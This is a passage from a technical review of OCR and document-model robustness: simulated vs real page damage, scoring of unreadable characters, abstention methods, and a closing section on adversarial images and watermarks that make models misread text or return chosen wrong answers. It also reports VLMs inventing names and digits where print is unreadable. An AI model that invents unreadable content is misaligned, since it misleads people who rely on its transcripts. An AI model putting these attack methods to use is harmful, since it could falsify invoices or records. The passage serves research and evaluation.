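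WeVisDoc-4B's small loss on Digital may be partly due to familiarity with simulated damage. According to *WeVisDoc*, its training pages had simulated damage from paper, copying, cameras and screens. Many simulators use the same basic operations, so a model trained on one simulator's effects will probably do well on another's. However, WeVisDoc-4B also does well on real pages, where it has the best score of the 19 end-to-end models.

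Even 0.64 overstates the correlation among similar models, because it partly reflects differences between kinds of model. VLMs tend to lose little in both versions, while pipelines tend to lose a lot. Within each kind, the correlation between losses is 0.70 for pipelines, 0.43 for end-to-end models and 0.42 for VLMs. The groups are small, so these figures are imprecise, and the plausible range for the last two runs from about 0 to 0.7. Removing Claude Opus 5 alone raises the correlation to 0.52 among VLMs and to 0.70 overall.

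Losses are an imperfect measure too. A model's two losses are both measured from the same Clean score, so if that score is a point too high by chance, both losses are a point too large, which makes them look more alike than they are. A weak model also has fewer points to lose. OpenOCR has the smallest loss on Real of any pipeline, at 6.97 points, but it scores 0 on tables even on Clean, so that third of its score can't fall. Its retention is 79%, worse than GLM-OCR's 85%.

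None of this tests whether the Digital and Real versions cause the same kinds of error, which the error-based definition of validity from the 1990s requires. The paper's examples suggest they sometimes don't. On a creased menu photographed at an angle, MinerU2.5-Pro left out "Hazelnut", which it had read correctly on Clean and Digital. Gemini-3.1-Pro turned a growth figure of +11% into 112% on an unevenly lit Digital page, but read it correctly on Clean and Real. The developers have released predictions from many of the models, so someone could count such errors across the whole set.

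### Why the recaptured pages cost more

The average loss is 8.27 points larger on Real than on Digital. Three differences between the versions could explain this gap, and each has different implications for simulation.

Some of the Real images are close to unreadable because a long web page has to shrink to fit into a photograph. If a page is five times as tall as it is wide and the image is 1,024 pixels high, the page is only 205 pixels wide, which leaves about three pixels of width for each character in a 60-character line. To find such cases, the developers picked out the 492 pages that are more than twice as tall as wide, and two people examined all three versions of each at full resolution. They judged 83 of the Real images, or 5.6% of the set, too hard to read to check against the ground truth. The Clean and Digital versions of those pages were readable.

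Leaving out the 83 images raises the Real score by an average of 2.32 points across the 51 models for which the paper reports this check. That is more than a quarter of the difference between the two losses. The true share could be smaller, because the comparison drops these 83 long pages from Real but keeps them in Clean. If they are also harder than average when clean, dropping them from both would close less of the gap. The share could also be larger, because the other 409 long pages lost resolution too, although people could still read them, and some pages of ordinary shape, which the review didn't cover, may be blurred.

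Excluding these images moves no model more than two places in the ranking, and Gemini 3.6 Flash still leads on Real. Simulated damage still predicts the real losses poorly, since GLM-OCR's loss becomes 7.83 and WeVisDoc-4B's 8.18. But anyone measuring how much damage reduces accuracy should exclude these images. Cui and colleagues retook such photographs for Real5, which is one reason scores there are higher.

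Severity is another likely cause. The Digital pages have only moderate damage, and stronger damage would presumably increase the losses. It would be easy to choose a setting that matched the average loss on Real, but this alone would not fix the ranking of the losses. If stronger damage simply multiplied every model's loss by 3.5, GLM-OCR would still look far more fragile than WeVisDoc-4B. Severity could explain the disagreement only if models respond differently to stronger damage, for instance if WeVisDoc-4B loses little up to a certain strength and then fails suddenly. Running the models at several strengths would show whether it does.

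The remaining cause is that the Digital and Real versions contain different damage. A tenth of the Digital pages imitate faxes and thermal prints, which none of the real routes includes. The Real pages include creases and photographed screens, but the paper lists neither creases nor moiré among the operations for the ten Digital scenes. The fold lines described earlier belong to the developers' separate generator. Real photographs also combine faults that the Digital version mostly keeps apart, because each Digital page has only one scene. For example, a phone photograph of a creased photocopy has copier damage, bent lines, perspective distortion and uneven light.

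This cause matters most for the value of simulation, because changing the strength of the simulated effects can't make up for a kind of damage that is missing. The published averages mix all the scenes and routes, so they can't be used to measure how large its effect is. But the released files label each image with its scene or route, so a researcher could compare the simulated copies of copies with the photographed photocopies, or check whether the compressed screenshots agree with the simulated compression. If agreement is good in those cases and poor for creased paper, the simulator needs new effects more than higher settings.

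### PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 on two physical tests

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has the highest Real5 score in Cui and colleagues' results, at 93.19. On PureDocBench, it averages 59.33 across the three versions and ranks 39th on the Real pages, with a score of 54.24. Real5 and the Real pages both consist largely of photographed paper and screens, and both use the same scoring formula.

Damage explains little of the difference, because PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scores only 64.46 on PureDocBench's clean pages. It scores 96.34 on the clean pages of OmniDocBench, whose earlier version supplied the pages for Real5. The gap is about 32 points before damage and 39 after. The model is a little more robust than average on PureDocBench. It loses 10.22 points on Real, while the average pipeline loses 14.23. It keeps 84% of its clean score, compared with 79% for TeleOCR.

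The pages themselves seem to be the problem. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scores 86.11 on clean academic pages. Over the whole Clean set, its table score is a respectable 82.70, but its text edit distance is 0.432, which is too high to come from a few misread letters. The model probably skips blocks of text or outputs them in a form that the scoring program can't match, perhaps because it has rarely seen the layouts of dashboards, forms and certificates. Developers have also had much longer to tune their models on OmniDocBench, which has been public since 2024.

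Scores also depend on how the model is run. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*, ran PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 on PureDocBench themselves and got 70.52 on Clean, 64.97 on Digital and 60.83 on Real. The average, 65.44, is six points above the leaderboard's figure for the same model. The losses relative to Clean barely changed, at 5.55 points on Digital and 9.69 on Real, compared with 5.17 and 10.22 on the leaderboard. Whatever differed between the two runs affected all three versions about equally, so it largely cancelled out in the losses. This is only one model, but it is a good practical reason to publish losses from matched versions as well as totals.

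A high rank on Real5 is therefore weak evidence that a model will read different documents well in the same physical condition. Kimi K2.6, a general VLM, is more than three points behind PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 on Real5 but almost 14 points ahead of it on PureDocBench's Real pages. An office choosing between them would learn more by testing both on a few dozen of its own pages than from either leaderboard.

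### Models since the leaderboard

OvisOCR3, which Xia and colleagues at Alibaba released in October 2026, has made the largest improvement on recaptured pages. It is the same size as its predecessor, OvisOCR2. The table compares the two:

| Model | Clean | Digital | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvisOCR2 | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 | 75.10 |
| OvisOCR3 | 85.89 | 82.98 | 78.05 | 82.31 |

The Real score rose by 11.6 points and the Clean score by 4.4, so most of the progress is in robustness. The gap between them fell from 15.04 points to 7.84. In July, *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* had listed degraded real images as a weakness. Xia and colleagues trained OvisOCR3 on data that included photographed and degraded documents, and added photographed pages in many languages at a later stage, which may be why the gap narrowed. They also changed much else in the training, so the comparison can't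 isolate the effect of the photographs.

They report that OvisOCR3 leads on all three versions, but their comparison leaves out TeleOCR, which scored higher on Clean, with 87.16. They also rank OvisOCR3 first on Real5, with 93.63. Their table gives Xiaomi-OCR-0 92.73, but its own developers reported 95.24, so OvisOCR3's lead on Real5 depends on which of those two scores one accepts.

A higher average score does not necessarily mean greater robustness. The model in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) averages 76.29, and the paper attributes its gains partly to better preservation of formulas and tables under degradation. But the model scores about eight points higher than the earlier Youtu-Parsing on each of the three versions, including Clean, so damage lowers its score by about as much as before.

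*P2TPO* (2026), on a method for training document parsers by reinforcement learning, reports 84.68 on Clean, 81.03 on Digital and 70.33 on Real for a model with 2 billion parameters. The model's Digital score is identical to that of GLM-5.3-Flash, but its Real score is 4.7 points lower. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because the scores are averages over five training runs with different random seeds and have standard deviations of only 0.6 to 0.7 points. With that much variation between runs, gaps of a point or less elsewhere on the leaderboard, such as the 0.46 points between first and second place on Real, may be due to chance.

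### A simulated scan that was too mild

In September 2026, researchers had an unplanned chance to compare a simulation with the pages it was meant to imitate. Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026), in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, describe their entry in DocSem, a contest in which a system reads a PDF, answers a question with a number and names the block of text that supports the answer. Each block has a printed identifier, such as "b06:", and an answer counts in the main score only if both the number and the identifier are right.

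Their system scored about 85% on the organisers' validation documents, which were clean digital files. It scored 13.58% on the test documents and finished 149th of 163 teams. The test files were low-resolution images with a diagonal "TESTING COPY" watermark across each page. The team had verified the files' checksums but had not looked at the pages. The best team scored 85% on the same files, so the answers were still recoverable.

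To find out how much of the collapse came from the images, Bondarenko and Nikitin damaged the validation documents to match. They rendered each page in greyscale at 72 dots per inch, added the watermark and a running header, and saved it as a JPEG at quality 55. The resolution was right, since the test pages had 69 to 78 dots per inch. They then read the pages with the OCR engine Tesseract and, separately, with a VLM that transcribed one page at a time. The results, in per cent, were:

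| Pages and reader | Correct numbers | Number and block both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, clean | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Validation, simulated scans, Tesseract | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Test scans, Tesseract | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Validation, simulated scans, VLM | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Test scans, VLM | 17.6 | 13.6 |

The simulation reproduced Tesseract's failure, in which the engine garbled the identifiers so badly that no answer counted. It predicted that the VLM would lose seven points, but the actual score was 62 points lower. The simulation would have correctly shown that the VLM was the better reader, but it would also have led the team to believe that the VLM had solved the problem. Kanungo and colleagues warned of this danger when they objected to validating a simulator through a single OCR engine.

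The shortfall reflects more than image damage, because the test documents also differed from the validation documents in other ways. They had eight pages and about four times as many blocks, and their identifiers were arbitrary strings, whereas the validation blocks were numbered in order. A VLM that sees b05 and b07 can guess that the smudged label between them is b06, so its perfect score on identifiers in the simulation may partly reflect guessing. Bondarenko and Nikitin also describe the test scans as dirtier than their imitation. They don't explain how the organisers made the scans, and software may well have added the watermark, so this comparison is with the pages used to test the system, not necessarily with physically damaged ones.

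A simple check that requires no ground truth could have shown that the simulation was too mild. Common words such as "the" and "of" make up a fairly steady share of English text, and the share falls when an OCR engine garbles them. In Tesseract's output, the typical share was 0.349 on the clean validation pages, 0.237 on the simulated scans and 0.153 on the test scans. The simulation therefore reproduced only about 57% of the drop between the clean pages and the real scans. An office could run the same comparison on its own scans before trusting a simulated test. The documents compared should be of the same type, because the share of common words also depends on how much of a page consists of tables and numbers.

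## KIE-HVQA: what a model should answer when the text cannot be read

Tests on matched versions score a model's reading of a damaged page against the text the page held before the damage. This works only if the text is still legible. If a stain completely hides a digit, these tests still count the original digit as the right answer, even though no reader could see it. A model that guesses the digit correctly gets full marks, while one that reports a gap loses some.

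A test builder can replace unreadable pages, as Cui and colleagues did when they retook photographs for Real5. Leaving them in, as PureDocBench does with 83 hard images, lowers every model's score and favours lucky guesses. A third option is to write ground truth that records only the legible text. IMPACT's transcribers did this for old books, and KIE-HVQA does it for damaged receipts and identity cards. KIE-HVQA also scores models on whether they report that a character is unreadable.

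### How KIE-HVQA damages and labels characters

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, which has 400 test questions. KIE stands for key information extraction, or finding particular facts in a document, such as the total on a receipt. The images come from OCRBench (a general test of text reading), the receipt collection WildReceipt, and 200 card and document templates that GPT-4o generated and the researchers filled with fictional details.

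Software located the characters of the answer and blurred or covered some of them at random. This simulated damage affects only the answer, so the rest of the page gives a model plenty of context to guess from.

Each character belongs to one of three classes. The model should copy clear characters. It should also copy partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise, but tag them as uncertain. It should replace each unreadable character with a space. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a completely hidden "ti". The model should tag the "e" in its working and give "Beau  ful" as the final text.

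To check the damage, He and colleagues cropped each damaged character and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge separately whether it was visible. Human experts looked only at the cases where the two models disagreed. This is a weakness because the classes depend on what people can recognise, and *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that people easily read cut and overlaid characters that leading VLMs could not. If both models fail on a character that a person could read, KIE-HVQA labels it unreadable and rewards a model for not reading it.

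The benchmark gives each model three scores, for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text. Each score is one minus the normalised edit distance, so 100% is a perfect match.

### One destroyed digit

Suppose an invoice number is 20487315 and a burn has destroyed the 7. The table compares four outputs under three scoring rules. The middle rule treats the final text as KIE-HVQA does, with a space in the ground truth in place of the lost digit. The last rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

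| Output | Edit distance from the original number | Similarity to ground truth with a gap | Points for right, abstained or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20487315 (correct guess) | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 20481315 (wrong guess) | 0.125 | 0.875 | −1 |
| 2048 315 (gap) | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 2048(illegible)315 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0 |

Under edit distance, a guess never scores worse than a one-character gap. A random digit is right one time in ten, which lowers the average distance to 0.1125. "(illegible)" is the most helpful answer for a clerk but gets by far the worst score, because the program counts the marker's 11 characters as errors. Under the DocVQA scoring that WildDoc uses, a distance that large scores zero. A scoring program therefore has to convert every accepted marker to a single symbol before it compares the texts. A space would be a poor choice because many invoice numbers contain spaces.

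The middle rule treats right and wrong guesses alike, which makes sense if the aim is to transcribe only what is visible. The points rule instead allows for guesses that have good support. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, guessing beats abstaining when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 99, it needs to be more than 99% likely, which is closer to what a payments department would want.

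Partial credit can undo this. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses the points rule but allows partly correct answers, so an answer with correctness $y$ earns $2y-1$ points. If $y$ is edit similarity, the wrong invoice number earns 0.75 points and again scores higher than the gap, so codes need all-or-nothing marking.

### Results by model

These are the averages over the whole of KIE-HVQA, in per cent:

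| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' trained model (7B) | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13.1 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

He and colleagues report that their model beats GPT-4o by about 28 points in "hallucination-free accuracy". That name is misleading, because the figure averages three similarity scores and doesn't measure the share of answers without invented text.

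The scores on clear characters are also implausibly low. GPT-4o could surely read more than 23% of legible characters, and damage can't explain why it did better on the unclear ones. More likely, it often failed to sort its answer into clear and unclear characters in the format the scoring program required. The researchers trained their own model on that format, and their training data included other material from WildReceipt, which makes up roughly 60% of the averages. Some of the 28 points must come from this training. The table also has copying errors. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL have identical results throughout, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same final-text score on cards.

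Comparing two versions of the trained model is more reliable. The model scored 44.2 on unclear characters when it was rewarded only for clear ones, and 61.3 when it was rewarded for all three parts. Models can evidently learn to handle unclear text better if the training rewards it.

### When a model should use context

Anyone who reads "inv_ice" on a bill knows which letter is missing, and a transcript that kept the gap would be harder to search. Knowledge of language probably helps with real damage too. *When Low CER is Not Enough*, the study of Uruguayan archives, reports a median character error rate of 1.7% for the VLM Qwen 3.6 on 175 pages of poor microfilm, against 11.9% for the traditional engine Tesseract.

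Context doesn't help a model recover an unreadable digit in an invoice number, since any digit is as plausible as another. Errors in names and amounts are more dangerous because they can look natural. In the Uruguayan study, VLMs added people to lists of names even where the print was clear, and replaced some countries and people with others. Investigators use these dictatorship records to identify victims, so one invented name can matter more than a page of misspellings. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images. Every model invented content where the evidence was damaged or missing, and did so more often for numbers than for words.

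Models can also rewrite legible text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 texts and rendered them as clean pages. A correct transcript keeps the altered spellings, such as "prbolem". On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by less than 0.8 points for traditional OCR but by up to 6.9 points for general VLMs. The rise for Gemini 3 Flash was only 0.23 points or less, so a strong language model doesn't have to rewrite what it reads. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions, where altered characters led all five VLMs further from the printed text than they led either traditional system.

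Qwen3.5-4B corrects altered words less often than Lee and colleagues suggest. They write that it rewrites 27.4% of these words, but that figure is the share of its errors that restore the original spelling. The model misread only 3% of the words with scrambled letters, so it restored the original spelling of fewer than 1% of them.

They also looked more closely at another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and the results are directly relevant to reading codes. When asked to read one highlighted word, it corrected 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters, but no strings of random letters. A random string doesn't resemble any known word, so there is nothing to correct it to. The model still misread some random strings, and its worst errors were often a different word from the same page. If that also happens with numbers, a model might read a damaged invoice number as the customer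 number printed above it.

Models probably rely more on context when the image is poor. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of image tokens, the units in which the model receives the picture. When the researchers disrupted the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell sharply with very few tokens but only slightly with more. A test builder can use the same method on damaged pages. If a model can read ordinary sentences through a stain but not random words in the same place, it is guessing from context.

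A sensible rule is to let models use context to fill in ordinary words but require them to mark what they reconstructed. For names, amounts and codes, they should leave a gap unless the rest of the page determines the missing value. Some account and card numbers include a check digit, from which a program can calculate a single missing digit, and a lost subtotal may be calculable from the other figures. The record should still show that the value was calculated and not read.

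### Getting models to abstain

Telling a model to mark gaps does not reliably stop it from inventing text. The Uruguayan study's prompt instructed models not to invent missing text and gave them a marker for unreadable passages. On a region with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs shown still produced plausible words, which differed between models.

Newer models can be much more candid when asked directly. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) showed seven models printed codes at less than half the size they needed to read them. None read a single code correctly, but they seldom claimed to. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reported high confidence in 98% of cases because they were confident that the code was *not* readable, though this at first looked like overconfidence. In this test, the whole code was too small, and the models had to judge whether they could read it. A model transcribing a full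 page can more easily guess a single burnt digit without saying so.

Confidence scores offer another way to decide. Yao and colleagues compared several methods on two small VLMs, using general questions about text in images and video. They measured how often each method made the right decision, which was to answer when the model was right and abstain when it was wrong:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
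|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Use the average probability of the output tokens | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Compare five sampled answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Train small classifiers on the model's internal states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The models rarely answered "I don't know" when they had that option. The classifiers did best, but they need access to the model's internals. Comparing sampled answers usually worked better on unfamiliar kinds of question.

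Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, instead compare a model's readings of slightly different versions of an image. Their program shows the model the original and four copies with small shifts or changes of crop and scale. It releases a reading only if enough of the five agree and the others are not too different, and it rejects text that is too long to fit the image. They tested the small model LLaVA-Phi3 on short crops of scene text, counting an error as extreme if correcting the reading took at least twice as many edits as there were characters in the text. Without the method, the model made extreme errors on 3.37% of images. The method released 89.5% of the readings, and 0.03% of those had extreme errors, compared with 1.96% when a confidence threshold released about as many.

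The method costs about 4.5 times as much as a single reading, and its results are less reassuring for invoices, where 23% of the readings it released still weren't exactly right. A single wrong digit never counts as an extreme error, and a model that infers the same wrong digit from context in all five views will pass. Different models invented different words in the Uruguayan study, so comparing two unrelated models may catch more of these guesses.

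Some benchmarks now score abstention directly. *MathDoc* (2026), which covers noisy exam papers, labels some questions as unrecognisable. A third of its final score depends on how many of these a model refuses and how many of its refusals are justified. But it counts an empty output as a refusal, so a model that overlooks a question can get credit for refusing it.

Filtering a model's answers afterwards may also help. Hwang and colleagues did this with a language model and reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36% on average and 88% in the best case.

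### What people can still read

KIE-HVQA has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of its "unreadable" characters a careful person could read. The test of human readers on WildDoc covers only pages that inspectors had accepted as legible.

Two newer studies collected such a baseline in different ways. For *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026), 15 volunteers gave 3,000 ratings of whether they could clearly read all the text, numbers and symbols on a page. They said yes for 99.2% of clean pages and 98.4% of pages with an ordinary watermark. Ratings are quick to collect, but the volunteers didn't have to transcribe anything, so someone who confidently misread a digit would still count as having read it.

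*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) set a stricter test by having ten people type the text they saw in 300 images, each designed to contain one text in outlines and another in shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, they read 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones exactly. At 64 by 64 pixels, they read none of the outlined texts but 98.7% of the shaded ones. A label such as "unreadable" is therefore valid only for a stated resolution, and the people who assign it should see the image at the size the model receives.

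The same method would suit damaged documents. Several people could transcribe each damaged field and mark the gaps, first from a crop of the field and then from the whole page. Characters they all read correctly from the crop are legible, and those they can supply only from the whole page depend on context. The test builder should print new random invoice numbers and other codes before damaging the paper, so that a correct answer can't come from memory or a familiar pattern.

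## High-frequency noise and adversarial text images

Most noise leaves a page legible to people. Its effect on a document model depends on how fine the noise is compared with the letter strokes, and even more on whether it is random or computed to cause an error.

### Strokes and noise have different spatial frequencies

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. At 300 dots per inch, the main strokes of 10-point type are about 4 pixels wide. A row of these strokes with gaps of the same width repeats every 8 pixels, so its frequency is 0.125 cycles per pixel. The finest pattern an image can hold switches between dark and light at every pixel and has a frequency of 0.5. A shadow that darkens gradually across the page has a frequency close to zero.

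Noise that changes each pixel independently contains all these frequencies equally. Filtering out the high ones removes much of the noise, but it also blurs the text, because the edge of a printed stroke changes from white to black within a pixel or so, and representing such a sharp change requires high frequencies.

A simple noise filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it, which cuts independent noise to a third of its strength. The middle of a stroke 4 pixels wide stays fully black. In a scan at 72 dots per inch, the same stroke is 1 pixel wide and its contrast with the paper also falls to a third, so it stands out from the noise no better than before. A decimal point that covers a single pixel keeps a ninth of its contrast. Its contrast relative to the noise therefore falls to a third, and a model could misread 12.50 as 1250.

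### Shrinking a page also shrinks the noise

Many document models resize a page before reading it. Suppose a tester adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 20, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the model averages each 2-by-2 block into one pixel. The variance of the noise is 400, the average of four pixels has a variance of 400/4 = 100, and the standard deviation falls to 10. If the model shrinks the page by a factor of $k$ in each direction, the noise falls to

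$$\sigma'=\frac{\sigma}{k}$$

A model that reduces a page from 300 to 100 dots per inch therefore receives noise of less than 7, while one that keeps the full size receives all 20. The second model's network may be more tolerant of noise even if that model makes more errors. To compare the networks, a tester should add the noise after resizing the page for each one. To predict results on an office's scans, it makes more sense to add the noise at the scanner's resolution and let each model resize the page as usual.

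White paper complicates this calculation because a pixel at 255 can't get brighter. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 darkens blank paper by about 8 levels on average and leaves a standard deviation of about 12. Averaging 2-by-2 blocks halves that standard deviation but doesn't undo the darkening.

Moiré, the ripple pattern in photographs of screens, hardly weakens when the page shrinks. Neighbouring pixels in a ripple have similar errors, so averaging doesn't cancel them. A ripple that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 99% of its strength after 2-by-2 averaging. Resizing can also create new ripples if the software keeps every second pixel instead of averaging. A fine pattern that repeats every 2.1 pixels then turns into bands 21 pixels apart in the smaller image, about the size of 10-point type at 150 dots per inch.

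JPEG artefacts depend on the content of the page. The format divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and usually stores the high frequencies least accurately, so blank paper stays clean while faint ripples appear around the letters. The errors within a block are correlated, so averaging small groups of pixels removes only some of them. JPEG compression also smooths away some of the existing noise, so adding noise before compression produces a different page from adding it afterwards.

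### The 2019 Fourier study

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how image classifiers respond to each frequency separately. They added a faint wave pattern with a single frequency and direction to the test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for other frequencies. The damaged image is

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

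where $X$ is the original image, $U_{i,j}$ is the wave pattern scaled to a standard size, $v$ is its strength and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. For ImageNet photographs they set $v$ to 15.7, which on an image 224 pixels square is a typical change of about 18 levels per pixel. Plotting the error for every wave gives a heat map of the frequencies that a classifier can't tolerate.

A classifier with ordinary training was highly sensitive to changes at all but the lowest frequencies. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made it much more tolerant of changes at high frequencies but less tolerant of changes at the lowest ones. Among common corruptions, training with noise helped against noise and many kinds of blur but hurt performance on fog and low contrast, which mainly change the low frequencies. Adversarial training, which uses images computed to fool the model, had a similar effect.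 In one result that Yin and colleagues cite, it lowered accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Frequency doesn't fully explain how well a classifier handles damaged images. Yin and colleagues also trained a classifier on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if only frequency mattered.

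These results come from classifiers of small photographs, so they are mainly of historical interest for document models, but they do suggest an experiment. Faded ink and broad stains mostly change low frequencies, while specks and ragged edges change high ones. If document models have the same trade-off, training on noisy scans could make a model worse at reading faded pages, and a test with only noisy scans would show the improvement but not the loss.

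### Random noise and regular patterns in tests of text reading

In the OCR-Robust pilot, which matched corruptions by how much they changed the image, random noise was fairly harmless. Gaussian noise cut accuracy by 11.9% on average, impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, by 14.0%, and shot noise, which imitates a camera sensor in poor light, by 9.1%. Glass blur cut accuracy by 44.5%, probably because it scrambles the strokes, while noise leaves them in place.

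The matching may exaggerate the difference. Noise changes the blank paper as well as the text, but blurring blank paper changes nothing. So when a noisy page and a blurred page differ from the original by the same amount, more of the change on the blurred page is probably in the letters. Cheng and colleagues list standard deviations of 15, 25 and 35 for Gaussian noise, but the pilot adjusted the strength to match the image distance, so it may not have used these values.

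The pilot is also weak evidence about which models tolerate noise best. Shot noise separated the six models almost as well as glass blur did (a separability of 0.253 against 0.258). But as with frost, the separability is more than twice the average loss, so some of the apparent differences between models must be due to chance.

Moiré lowered performance by only 4.7%, but the simulation was simple and just added a regular wave pattern. The three listed settings change how fine the ripples are. Finer ripples don't necessarily make text harder to read, so these settings aren't severity levels in the usual sense.

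Stronger patterns can stop OCR almost completely. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, tried to make university assignments hard for students to copy into a chatbot. They rendered the text as images and added stripes, spots, uneven opacity and altered spacing. Of the changes to the image, stripes did the most harm, raising the character error rate by an average of 35.9 points. With all the changes combined, the error rates in per cent were:

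| OCR system | Nine university assignments | School reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9 → 55.9 | 7.3 → 81.1 |
| Tesseract | 2.3 → 100.0 | 1.0 → 38.8 |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7 → 48.1 | 0.8 → 90.4 |

Tesseract did worst on the altered assignments and best on the altered passages, so neither set alone shows which system is most robust. GOT-OCR2's high error on clean assignments suggests a problem unrelated to image quality. Salaun and colleagues aimed to preserve only some readability for people, so the damage to parts of this text may exceed what counts as a corruption.

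### Noise computed to cause an error

Instead of adding random noise, an attacker can search for the change that harms a particular model most. Let $x$ be the clean image, $t$ the correct text, $f$ the model and $L$ a measure of its error. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\;L\bigl(f(x'),t\bigr)\quad\text{such that}\quad D(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures how far the altered image is from the original and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change. In a targeted attack, the aim is to make the model return a particular wrong text. Most of the studies below are white-box tests, in which the researchers had access to the model's parameters and could calculate how each pixel affects the output.

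Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, used adversarial images to try to make Tesseract read words as their opposites. They chose 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings but similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", and rendered them in 16 fonts. The attack worked for 79% of the words in regular Courier and 97% in the best cases, with an average of about 93% across the fonts. Tesseract had read at least 96% of the clean words correctly in every font.

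The attack also worked on whole documents. In an email, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". In a statement about troops in Afghanistan, it read "increase" as "decrease" and "increases" as "decreases", which reversed the stated American policy. Only four letters in the statement's roughly 1,000 characters were wrong, so the attack would barely change the edit distance.

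Small changes like these are easy to see on a white background, so researchers began hiding them in watermarks. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) reports a high success rate on 158 pairs of original and target text. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) then tested the method on Calamari-OCR, an open-source engine. Every targeted attack succeeded, and hiding the changes in a watermark reduced the alteration of the image by about 60%.

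As a control, Chen and colleagues tested an ordinary watermark with no computed changes. It lowered Calamari's accuracy from 100% to 77% in Georgia and to 7% in the thinner Courier, so much of the vulnerability was to any mark over the text. They also computed watermarks that pushed the engine towards the correct text, which brought its accuracy back to 100% in all five fonts.

### Tests of newer document models

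In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions directly from a page image. They tried to make the models give stock replies such as "No Answer" on 1,000 invoice documents. For one chosen question, small changes across the page succeeded on nearly 100% of documents with Pix2Struct and just under 80% with Donut, even though the changes allowed for Donut were four times as large. Confining the changes to a square in one corner, about 1.6% of an A4 page, still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

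Answers to the other questions about the same invoice mostly did not change, so a clerk who checked the date and the supplier's name might not notice that the model had misread the total. Controlling several answers at once was much harder, and attacks on Donut almost never succeeded with two questions. The researchers write that the method could also produce false payment amounts, but they tested only the stock replies. Both models also read these invoices poorly before any attack, scoring 51% and 41% on the usual measure for document questions.

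An attack can also target the positions of words. Some document models receive the output of an OCR engine, including a box around each word or line. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) shifted those boxes slightly in tests of six model families. Computed shifts did more harm than random shifts in every model they tested.

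The clearest comparison between random and computed noise comes from *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*. The researchers covered 1,285 pages from DocVQA with the repeated word "confidential" and changed only pixels inside its strokes, which took up about 8% of each page. As a control, they put random noise of about the same strength in the same strokes. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly on the clean page but failed on the altered one:

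| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| With random noise | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| With computed changes | 96.8% | 71.9% |

Volunteers judged all the text legible on about 98% of the pages with computed changes, almost the same share as for pages with an ordinary watermark.

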